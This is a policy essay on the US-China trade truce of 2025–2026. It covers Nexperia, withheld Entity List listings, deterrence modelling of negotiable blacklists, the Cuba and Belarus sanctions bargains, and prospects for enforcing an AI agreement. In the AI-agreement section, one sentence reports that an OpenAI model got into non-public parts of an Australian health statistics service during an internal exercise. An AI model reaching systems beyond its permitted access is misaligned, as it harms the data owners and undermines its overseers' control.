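The truce created an awkward problem for the Netherlands. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, basic components that carmakers use by the billion. Its sole owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. That listing did not cover Nexperia under the old standard but would under the 50% test.

American officials discussed the planned Affiliates Rule with the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025, according to court documents published that October. They warned that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to qualify for an exemption. On 30 September, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block the company's decisions. Within days, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang at the request of other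 Nexperia executives and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

On 4 October China barred Nexperia from exporting the chips it finished in China. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its products at a plant in Dongguan, so carmakers on three continents began to run short of chips. Honda cut production in North America.

The United States then suspended the rule under the Busan deal, to which the Dutch were not a party. This removed the most urgent reason for changing Nexperia's management about a month after the Dutch had changed it, and left them with a divided company and a furious Chinese government. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of the company. By then the Dutch and Chinese halves of Nexperia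 had stopped cooperating, and the Dutch side was no longer sending wafers to Dongguan.

The Dutch gave their own reasons for intervening at Nexperia, and they also benefited from the Busan deal. The government denied acting under American pressure. Karremans mainly cited a fear that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe, and the court acted on evidence of mismanagement that would have mattered without any American rule. According to the White House, China agreed in the deal to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume shipments, and Beijing began to grant exemptions from its export ban in November.

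The suspension still gives allies a reason to hesitate the next time Washington asks them to act. The Netherlands could reasonably have expected the Affiliates Rule to last for years, because BIS had issued it as a permanent correction of a loophole. An ally that removes a Chinese owner cannot easily put that owner back if Washington changes its mind six weeks later, and Chinese retaliation falls on the ally first. A cautious minister would now want to know how long an American rule will last before doing anything irreversible to comply with it. If the suspension expires, the rule will again apply to Nexperia as a company wholly owned by a listed firm. It is unclear whether a court-appointed administrator changes that, because the rule depends on who owns a company rather than who runs it.

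### The listings that BIS did not publish

The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule publicly, but its other concession, leaving approved listings unpublished, became known only in June 2026, through Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. One of the article's sources said the backlog included at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chipmaking, chipmaking tools and AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had reportedly been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions.

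BIS had made no additions of any kind since October. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this was the longest gap in more than a decade. At its average pace from 2018 to 2024, BIS would have made about seven rounds of additions in that time.

Of the companies awaiting listing, DeepSeek got the most press attention, but some of the obscure ones probably mattered more. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and Anthropic said that DeepSeek had illicitly extracted capabilities from its models. But country-wide rules already restricted DeepSeek's access to chips, so a listing would have added less, and every exporter already knew of the company. Several of the lesser-known companies had allegedly supplied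 parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025, and dozens had allegedly sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that American suppliers may not know what such firms do, and a listing would have publicly warned them.

The evidence for this restraint comes mostly from anonymous sources. When Reuters asked BIS about the account, the agency did not deny it and said it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, saw the gap in listings as proof that trade policy was overshadowing a critical national security tool.

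Beijing's response was a little contradictory. Its foreign ministry condemned the Entity List as an abuse of national security, while Hu Qimu, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), called the reported delay "a positive signal". Hu added that such lists had done little to slow Chinese technology and had encouraged companies to replace American suppliers. If so, it is odd that Beijing values the delay so much, though a government may object to an insult, or to the cost of replacing suppliers, even when the measure fails in the long run.

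The Financial Times had reported a similar decision in December 2025. Its sources said that, because of the truce, the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that deeply penetrated the networks of American phone companies. The Treasury had set a precedent in January 2025, under Biden, by sanctioning one Chinese company for its part in the campaign. The evidence of forbearance is weaker here than with the Entity List, because no committee is known to have approved the sanctions. They might also have achieved little, since a Chinese spy agency is unlikely to keep much money in American banks. Sanctions on its contractors, which the administration had also reportedly planned, could have done more harm.

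### The Pentagon's list and China's reply

The Pentagon eventually diverged from BIS. In November 2025 it emerged that the Pentagon had told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on its list of Chinese military companies. In February 2026 it posted an updated list that included them, then withdrew it the same day without explanation. Trump was due to visit Beijing that spring. He went in May, and the Pentagon published the list on 8 June. The list now names 188 entities (Jamison 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*).

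The dates suggest that officials waited for the summit, although the Pentagon has not confirmed this. Waiting indefinitely would have meant ignoring the law, which requires the Pentagon to update its list every year. BIS has no such deadline for the Entity List, which is also a greater provocation than the Pentagon's list.

China still retaliated. On 22 June it put 10 American companies on its export control list, including the drone maker Red Cat, the vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, and MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are both trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths. The formal announcement cited national security and non-proliferation. In a separate statement, reported in Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026), a spokesperson said the measure followed the Pentagon's "wrongful act". China also barred 46 American firms from government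 procurement that day, according to *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026).

Kessler's reported worry about escalation was therefore reasonable. Ten American companies had lost their Chinese supplies because of a list with few direct consequences, and the committee's 100 or so listings would have done more damage to China. But the truce survived, as it had survived the listing of 23 Chinese firms in September 2025. Only the Affiliates Rule, which affected every listed company at once, came shortly before a Chinese response large enough to threaten American industry. BIS could perhaps have published the listings a few at a time, starting with the drone suppliers, without losing the truce. But it would have risked the supply of rare earths that American defence and car companies could not get elsewhere, and an outsider doesn't know what Chinese officials had threatened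 in private.

After the Geneva talks, China suspended its measures against 11 American entities on its unreliable entity list and 16 on its export control list for 90 days. It renewed the suspensions in August 2025 and then, after Busan, for a year. It also removed the restrictions on 15 other American firms. The 10 companies listed in June 2026 are in neither of the suspended groups, so they remain cut off, and a Chinese negotiator can now offer to delist them.

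### Two more months

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. On 23 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and announced that the truce, due to end in November, would run until 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent complained that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods. He hoped for "a bigger deal" but did not promise one by January. China's commerce ministry said the extra time would let both countries assess how well they were carrying out their existing arrangement, according to The News International's *China says truce extension gives new momentum to US trade talks* (2026).

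The two governments carried out the extension within days of each other. BIS filed its new stay of the Affiliates Rule on 5 November, four days before the old one expired. The next day, the US Trade Representative extended the suspension of measures against Chinese shipping. The following Monday, China extended the suspensions for the 11 and 16 American firms, kept a 24% tariff on hold, and renewed its waivers for certain minerals and its pause on port fees, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

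Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. The complaint is fair for some of the measures of 2025, but China had used rare earths and its own lists in much the same way.

American courts had meanwhile ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration planned to replace them under a different law, Section 301, and China reserved the right to adjust its own tariffs in response. With part of its tariff leverage in doubt, the administration probably had more reason to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended as a bargaining chip than to repeal it.

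### Controls that Washington did not trade

Ten days after China renewed its suspensions, the United States published its rule on renting advanced chips remotely. Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad to get around the limits on what they could import. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented overseas computing would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, except for American-owned buyers that report to the bureau. The rule separately exempts computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

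The administration released the rule the same week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing protested that the rule broke the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. On 24 November, however, it extended its pause on a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It could have retaliated by letting the pause expire three days later. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was having "some patience" and still had many options, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described the policy as keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce, while keeping a way to escalate if the next American rule went further.

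The rule is good evidence that the truce did not stop all new controls, but weaker evidence that Washington had a settled policy of keeping security out of the bargaining. It appeared after the Republicans lost the midterm elections and during a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that American officials suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. Both events strengthened those in Washington who wanted a harder line. Officials also review licences under the rule case by case, at least for the five countries, so they could later enforce it more or less strictly to suit the talks.

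On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, in what may have been its first additions in more than a year. The notice cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that it did not accuse them of having diverted anything. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. DeepSeek and CXMT, the best-known companies still awaiting listing, were not among the seven.

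Megaspeed long escaped a listing, although the government had been investigating it since 2024 and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay, telling CNBC that "many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen". Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick by saying, in the words of *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), that Lutnick "was simply being careful not to upset China". Trump's defense is the nearest thing to an official admission that the government delayed a listing for diplomatic reasons, and it concerned a company outside China. BIS listed Megaspeed only when the scandal had made delay more damaging at home than a listing would be abroad. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, had just proposed a bill to force Commerce to decide within 30 days.

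The Megaspeed listing also illustrates what the suspended rule would have done. Without the rule, BIS had to name Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, separately. If Megaspeed sets up another subsidiary, that company will be free to buy until officials find it and vote to list it, unless another rule applies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also questioned the listing because BIS had left out the footnote it often uses to cover foreign-made chips. BIS replied that its existing rules covered any advanced AI chip shipped to these firms.

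Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, a few weeks before the suspensions expire. An American investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs, should finish by the end of the year. By then, Congress may have reduced what Trump can offer. Members of both parties want to attach several bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. If those bills became law, Trump could suspend them only if Congress had included a waiver.

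## Does negotiability weaken deterrence?

The truce got American factories the rare earths they needed, but its critics fear that firms tempted to break the export rules could eventually stop taking the threat of a listing seriously. CSIS argues that by bartering with export controls, the United States has already lost the ability to use them to protect national security.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain. In those terms, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

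1. A firm decides whether to break the rules by comparing what it would gain with what it expects to lose.
2. What it expects to lose depends on the chance of getting caught, the chance that officials then publish a listing, and how long the listing lasts.
3. Bargaining makes listings less likely and shorter.
4. Firms and their governments notice.
5. More firms therefore break the rules.

### The expected cost of a violation

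The expected cost of a violation is

*p* × *q* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rE*]

where *p* is the chance that officials catch the firm, *q* is the chance that they then list it, and *r* is the chance that it gets off the list early. *L* is what the firm loses from a lasting listing. *E* is what it loses if it gets off early, including any fine. Forbearance lowers *q*, and deals to delist firms raise *r*.

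Suppose a firm could make $2 billion from an illegal sale. The figures below are invented, with money in billions of dollars.

| Policy | *p* | *q* | *r* | *L* | *E* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials list every violator they catch, for good | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | – | 3.00 |
| They hold back 40% of listings | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | – | 1.80 |
| They release half of listed firms early | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.86 |
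| They do both | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
| They do both, but monitor the firm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.98 |

Under the strictest policy, the firm expects to lose more from a prohibited sale than it gains, so it should obey the rules. Either kind of leniency alone makes the sale worthwhile, and both together cut the expected cost to little more than half the gain.

Officials could bargain just as much and still deter the firm if they caught it more often. In this example, *p* would have to exceed about 54%. A penalty settlement might achieve that, because a monitor inside a company sees much more than an inspector outside it. But the monitor watches only the firm that settled. Every other company still faces a 30% chance of getting caught, so a settlement can deter one firm from reoffending while leading the rest to expect a lighter penalty for a first offence. A political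 exchange normally brings no monitor, and the firm's government makes the concessions instead of the firm, so *E* is probably lower as well.

Refusing ever to bargain can also weaken deterrence. A firm that expects to stay on the list permanently has lost its $10 billion whatever it does next. If another violation would only bring a slightly tighter listing, costing a further $0.5 billion, a 30% chance of getting caught adds just $0.15 billion to its expected losses. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes outlaws who reoffend because "they can only hang me once".

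Now suppose the same firm has an even chance of a release that would win back $6 billion, and would lose that chance if caught again. The added cost of another violation rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 6, or $0.9 billion. Hope of release can therefore deter, but only if the release depends on the firm's own conduct. If its government will secure the release anyway, another violation doesn't put it at risk. In practice, a listed firm also has prosecutors and denial orders to fear, so it rarely has as little to lose as the example suggests.

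### What deters companies

In the formula, halving the chance of getting caught weakens deterrence as much as halving the penalty, but research on crime suggests that people don't respond that way. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found far more consistent evidence for a deterrent effect from the certainty of punishment than from its severity. Most of the evidence on certainty came from studies of the chance of arrest, and making long prison sentences longer seemed to deter very little.

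If companies behave similarly, delisting a firm early weakens deterrence less than the table implies. The effect of withholding listings is harder to judge, because it makes punishment less certain without changing the chance of detection, and Nagin's evidence is mostly about detection.

Companies may not behave similarly. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested an expected-cost model on businesses in 1991. They asked the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes how likely they thought detection and punishment were, and compared the answers with how well each home complied with the regulations. Harsher expected penalties made no clear difference, and the expected chance of detection had a small effect at most. Nursing homes don't face anything like a denial order, so the result may not carry over to a chipmaker. But it does fit ZTE, whose managers lied about bonuses while the company was threatened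 with a ban.

The model also fits some violators much better than others. A large manufacturer has plenty to lose from a listing. A trading company with a rented office and two employees can close and reopen under another name, so its loss from a listing, *L*, is close to zero, and a permanent listing would hardly deter it more than a negotiable one. Many of the firms that divert chips and drone parts are probably more like the trading company.

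### How far bargaining has gone

The chance of a listing has fallen. CSIS found that the US added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, then 50 a year until 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. But additions almost stopped after the truce of October 2025. Before the truce, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment noticed officials hesitating over new controls on chipmaking equipment for fear of reigniting the trade war, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher: US Seems ‘Hesitant’ to Control Chip Equipment*. The Pentagon's withdrawal of its list in February 2026 seems to fit the same pattern, since Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* attributes it to White House pressure.

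A withheld listing may still be imposed later, and a firm that expects this gains less from the truce. If a listing would cost the firm $2 billion a year for five years, a one-year delay saves it a fifth of the loss, which is a much smaller change than the 40% cut in *q* in the table. The effect on deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether firms see the truce as a postponement or an amnesty.

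There is less evidence that bargaining shortens listings. The Chinese police laboratory came off the list in an exchange, and ZTE escaped its ban within 89 days, but Huawei has stayed listed throughout. A Chinese firm looking at this record would probably put its chance of early release well below half. Forbearance is therefore the larger problem for deterrence, even though delistings get more attention.

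### What other targets learn

Bargains can weaken deterrence only if other potential targets draw conclusions from them. The most direct evidence comes from *Sending a Message* (Peterson 2013), a study of American sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000. It found strong evidence that the next target was less likely to give in when the United States had recently backed down from a threat, and weaker evidence that targets were more likely to give in when it had recently carried one out. If both results hold, a government that backs down once can't easily repair the damage by carrying out one later threat.

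The study supports the critics only indirectly. It covers governments under threat, but most of the firms that BIS lists never receive a threat. It also concerns cases in which Washington made a threat and then did nothing, whereas in a political exchange Washington gets something in return. A government that watched China resume cooperation on fentanyl to get a police laboratory delisted might conclude that removing an American listing is worth a concession, which would make the next listing more useful as leverage. Firms could still draw the opposite lesson, since the laboratory itself conceded nothing.

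Political scientists also disagree about whether reputations carry from one dispute to another. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro summarise the debate in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). Jonathan Mercer argued that observers often attribute a government's behaviour to its circumstances, so they learn little from it about how that government will behave in different ones. Daryl Press held that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests at stake at the time. Other scholars have found that past behaviour does shape expectations, though its importance fades. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth found in 2018 that reputations attach more to leaders who have unusual influence over a policy, but can also outlast an administration.

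If Press's sceptical view also holds for blacklists, a Chinese firm cares whether Beijing has something that Washington badly needs today, and hardly at all that Trump rescued ZTE in 2018. Past bargains would then do no lasting harm to deterrence, but refusing to bargain would do little to strengthen it, because everyone could see that American carmakers still needed Chinese magnets. To restore deterrence, the United States would have to find other sources of magnets.

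The damage may be temporary if reputations belong to leaders rather than countries, which is likely for export controls because Trump has made so many of the decisions personally. A successor could make companies take the threat seriously again by listing the firms in the backlog. But firms plan over many years, and they have now seen that any American president can negotiate over these restrictions.

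Even reputation scholars leave open whether firms commit more export violations after their governments bargain successfully, and nobody appears to have measured it. ZTE's later conduct doesn't settle the question, and national figures would be hard to interpret because officials discover only some violations. The number of listings is a poor measure of the rest, since a policy of withholding listings lowers the count even if violations don't fall.

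### The promise to stop

Governments also use listings to get something from other governments, which requires the listings to be negotiable. By various counts, American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. Pauly argues that targets refuse partly because they expect to be punished even if they comply, and not only because the threats are weak or hard to believe, which is the usual explanation. In Pauly's account, many failed threats lacked "coercive assurance", a pledge not to punish a target that complies.

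Let *t* be the chance that the target is punished if it refuses, *s* the chance that it is punished if it complies, and *D* the damage from punishment. Complying spares the target (*t* − *s*) × *D* in damage on average, so it should comply if the concession would do it less harm than that. With *D* at 10, *t* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.1, the target would accept any concession that does it less than 8 in harm. If *s* rises to 0.8, that limit falls to 1, and making the threat completely certain (*t* = 1) would raise it only to 2.

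Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that steps that make a threat more believable often also raise *s*. A president who wins over Congress to pass tougher sanctions may be unable to lift them. A government that makes several demands may keep up the pressure even after one is met. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up nuclear weapons when sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. Iraqi leaders came to believe in the 1990s that no amount of compliance would end sanctions, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

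A promise can also fail because of events elsewhere. In 2023, Washington agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil money in return for five American detainees. Iran released them, and the money moved to Qatar. Before Iran could spend any of it, Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again.

Cebul and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Participants imagined advising the US government in 2025, when China demanded recognition of its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. China's good record made participants about 13% less willing to resist its demand but had no detectable effect on how seriously they took China's threat.

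This is encouraging for anyone who thinks a government must choose between being feared and being trusted. But the experiment surveyed ordinary people about an imaginary crisis, and officials in Beijing may reason differently. It also complicates Pauly's claim that strength hinders coercion. Telling participants that China was militarily superior made its assurances less believable, but it made its threats more believable by about twice as much, and on balance participants became more willing to give in.

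Deterring firms requires less reassurance than coercing governments does, because a firm that hasn't been listed can see that obeying the rules has kept it off the list so far. After a listing, deterring the firm and coercing its government can conflict. Officials might keep a firm on the list after it stops the conduct that put it there, until its government buys more soybeans. Or its government might get it released before it reforms. In both cases, the firm learns that its release doesn't depend on whether it reforms. In Pauly's terms, officials have entangled a demand on the firm with a demand on its government by attaching both to a single punishment.

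### Cuba and the terrorism list

Cuba has more experience than most countries with how long American relief lasts. The United States put it on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982, removed it in 2015 and put it back in January 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *Cuba's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden started to remove it again. Cuba announced the same day that it would release 553 prisoners.

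The paperwork for Cuba's delisting didn't mention prisoners. In *Certification of Rescission of Cuba's Designation as a State Sponsor of Terrorism*, Biden (2025) stated, as the law required, that Cuba had not supported international terrorism in the previous six months and had promised not to in future. Havana attributed the prisoner releases to its talks with the Vatican. Both governments denied any agreement, as Amnesty International's *Cuba* (2025) notes, though White House sources confirmed that the releases would follow.

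Republicans did not expect the decision to survive. Fortune (2025) quotes Carlos Gimenez, a Florida congressman, promising that Cuba would be back on the list after Trump's inauguration. On 20 January Trump revoked Biden's certification in an order that also cancelled several of Biden's other sanctions decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions Policy in the 119th Congress*. The removal had not yet taken effect because the law requires 45 days' notice to Congress. Nothing suggests that Cuba had broken a promise in the six days since Biden's certification.

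In Pauly's terms, the chance of punishment after compliance was close to 1, and anyone who followed American politics could have known it. Cuba still went through with the releases. It had freed 192 people by the time Trump acted, and then it stopped. But it later resumed, and in March its top court announced that all 553 were free, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cuba releases last of 553 prisoners under Biden-era deal* (2025).

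Cuba may have wanted to keep its word to the Vatican, or hoped to win goodwill from Trump. It had also given up less for its removal from the terrorism list than it might seem, because the removal was worth little. Baker McKenzie points out that Cuba was already under comprehensive sanctions, so the listing made only a limited difference. A country that expected large benefits and lost them in a week would probably have reacted more strongly.

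The reversal is more likely to affect how much Washington must offer or threaten in the next bargain. A bank that might once have reopened its Cuban business after a delisting would now worry that the next president could reverse it. Relief that banks and investors ignore is worth little to Havana, so Washington has to offer more of it, or apply more pressure, to get the same concession. Washington chose pressure, and had been blockading Cuba's oil for months by the time Cuba announced the release of another 2,010 prisoners in April 2026, as Michigan Public's *Cuba releasing 2,010 prisoners as the US pressures the island's government* (2026) reports. Cuba has freed prisoners at key moments before, so the blockade may not have been the reason. If it was, a sufficiently painful threat can still get results after a broken promise, which is consistent with Pauly's view that targets accept worse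 odds to escape worse pain.

Cuba also has trouble working out what would earn a lasting removal. An article in Just Security argues that the American complaints have little to do with terrorism as the law defines it. They include sheltering American fugitives, some since the 1970s, and hosting Colombian rebel negotiators for peace talks at the Colombian government's request. Even if Cuba handed over a fugitive, it couldn't undo having hosted the talks.

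### Belarus and the supply of prisoners

If a government can trade something away at a profit, it has a reason to acquire more of it. Belarus is the example that critics of such bargains usually cite. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, has released political prisoners in batches since June 2025 while the United States has lifted sanctions. Baradzin (2026), in *The Belarus bargaining trap*, lists the first four batches, and ABC News' *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the US lifting some sanctions* (2026) reports a later one:

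| Date | Released | American relief reported around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 14 | None |
| September 2025 | 52 | The state airline |
| December 2025 | 123 | Potash, a fertiliser ingredient and major export |
| March 2026 | 250 | Two state banks, the finance ministry and potash producers |
| September 2026 | 25 | Two companies |

Belarus kept making arrests. The human rights group Viasna identified 33 new political prisoners in November 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Prisoner releases are welcome news*. At that rate, Belarus would take less than eight months to replace the 250 people freed in March. Maria Guryeva of Amnesty International told IPS that the process was "like a revolving door".

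The number of political prisoners in Belarus has nevertheless fallen. The Moscow Times' *Freeing Political Prisoners Does Not Cure the Disease of Dictatorship* (2025) put it at 1,227 that December and argued that deals with Lukashenko make the number of victims grow. By September 2026 Viasna counted 887, which suggests that Belarus was releasing political prisoners faster than it was jailing new ones.

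This doesn't prove that the deals left arrests unaffected, because nobody knows how many people Lukashenko would have jailed without them. Baradzin, a former political prisoner, writes that Belarus jails opponents mainly to suppress dissent, as it did long before the negotiations, and that the prisoners' value abroad comes afterwards. The stronger complaint may be that release often means exile. More than half of the people freed in 2025 had to leave the country, and when the opposition leader Mikola Statkevich refused to go, the authorities put him back in prison.

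There is also a good case for the deals. The United States imposed most of its sanctions over human rights abuses, according to the Kyiv Independent, so lifting them as prisoners go free at least relates to the original offence. Hundreds of people are out of prison, and Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the exiled opposition leader, thanked Trump for that while insisting that the aim should be "to empty the prisons, not to rehabilitate the dictatorship".

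Blacklisting a company is much easier than imprisoning someone. It takes a committee vote and a notice, and it hurts nobody physically, so officials should have fewer scruples about using it to create bargaining chips. Whatever its motive, China gained something new to offer when it listed 10 American companies in June 2026. American officials have some reason not to accumulate listings to trade away, because each one reduces American exporters' sales and may provoke retaliation. During the truce, they held listings back.

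Listing firms to use as bargaining chips would weaken deterrence in a way the formula misses, because the formula assumes that law-abiding firms are never listed. Suppose officials list some innocent firms for this purpose, giving a law-abiding firm a 15% chance of being listed. If a violator's overall chance is still 30% and a listing costs $10 billion, breaking the rules adds only $1.5 billion to the firm's expected losses, down from $3 billion. The $2 billion sale then becomes worthwhile, even though every listing is permanent. Declining to list violators for diplomatic reasons has a similar effect, since in both cases whether a firm is listed depends less on its conduct and more on the timing of diplomacy.

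### Whether allies follow

The loss from a listing, *L*, depends heavily on what a firm can buy elsewhere. If Dutch and Japanese suppliers kept selling to it, its loss might be $6 billion instead of $10 billion. Even the strictest policy in the table would then cost the firm an expected $1.8 billion, too little to stop the sale.

American bargaining seems to make allies less willing to help. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a 2025 war game in which teams played governments in trade conflicts with the United States. Emily Kilcrease, who directs its economic security programme, said that the teams "froze" their efforts to depend less on China once Washington put a trade deal first, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China*. She added that Japan and the Netherlands, which had tightened controls on chipmaking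 equipment under American pressure, would now have to ask how long any American position would last.

A war game shows what its players thought governments would do, and Kilcrease wondered how much of it would happen in reality. CSIS similarly reports that allies fear being "left holding the bag" if Washington reverses course, a fair description of the Dutch experience with Nexperia. It adds that allies begin to doubt a control's purpose once the United States has traded a similar one for economic gains. A Japanese minister can justify lost exports to voters on security grounds, but would struggle to justify them as a way to help the United States sell soybeans.

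Allies have other reasons to hesitate, including fear of Chinese export restrictions. China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, and in the first two months its shipments of the controlled products fell by 43% and of rare earths by 78%, according to CSIS. A government that fears the same treatment may decline to join an American control even if Washington is firmly committed to it. Bargaining may therefore explain only part of any reluctance, though it also gives reluctant governments a respectable excuse.

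### Denying technology

Some listings are not meant to deter anyone. Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, interprets the Bureau of Industry and Security's documents to mean that listings are mainly intended to keep foreign armed forces and security services from getting technology that would strengthen them. A chipmaker listed for this reason may have broken no rule, and no change in its behaviour would make its chips less useful to an army.

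Officials can judge this kind of listing by what it keeps the firm from obtaining. Lifting it early has an immediate drawback, whatever other firms conclude, because the firm keeps any machines that arrive during a six-month reprieve. The trade may still be worthwhile if the other government's concession is worth more than the technology.

A short restriction can be worse than either a long one or none. When the United States cut off chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese companies developing their own. Washington lifted the restriction within weeks, but CSIS reports that the urgency in Beijing remained. The United States had given China a reason to replace American software, then let it keep using that software while it did so. CSIS expects buyers in other countries to stop using American goods in their designs too, if they think Washington might cut them off without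 warning.

Triolo doubts that permanent controls are the answer, because they also encourage substitution. He argues that the controls since 2022 have helped create Chinese toolmakers that now compete with American ones abroad. The controls also forced American companies to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories, so the United States knows less about what happens inside them. In the model's terms, strict denial has probably lowered *p*, the chance of catching a violation.

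Country-wide rules already limit the chips that DeepSeek can buy, so withholding its listing gave away little technology. The main cost was to deterrence.

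## Can a traded blacklist enforce an AI agreement?

Weaker deterrence would matter more if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development and relied on blacklists to punish labs that broke the limit. They have no such agreement so far. In 2026 they started a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents, but neither limits AI development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

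Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, before the White House had formally announced anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices, partly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump sounded less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

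American and Chinese officials had already held one AI dialogue, in May 2024 under Biden, and it ended without a joint statement. The Chinese side used it to object to American controls on AI chips, so export restrictions have been part of these talks from the start.

The agreement from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 also has little detail. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another round of talks in November and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what to do after a warning. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about an incident like the one in June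 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But exchanging methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

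Shortly before the September summit, Bessent discussed AI and trade with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) describes the meeting as preparation for possible agreements on both. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers military use of AI and does not limit what labs may train. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised November round as a separate meeting.

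### How proposed agreements would use trade restrictions

Researchers have drafted agreements that would go much further. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than firms. To earn a certificate, a country would have to regulate its own labs. It might, for instance, require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Large data centres would also need licences and could not rent computing power to unlicensed labs.

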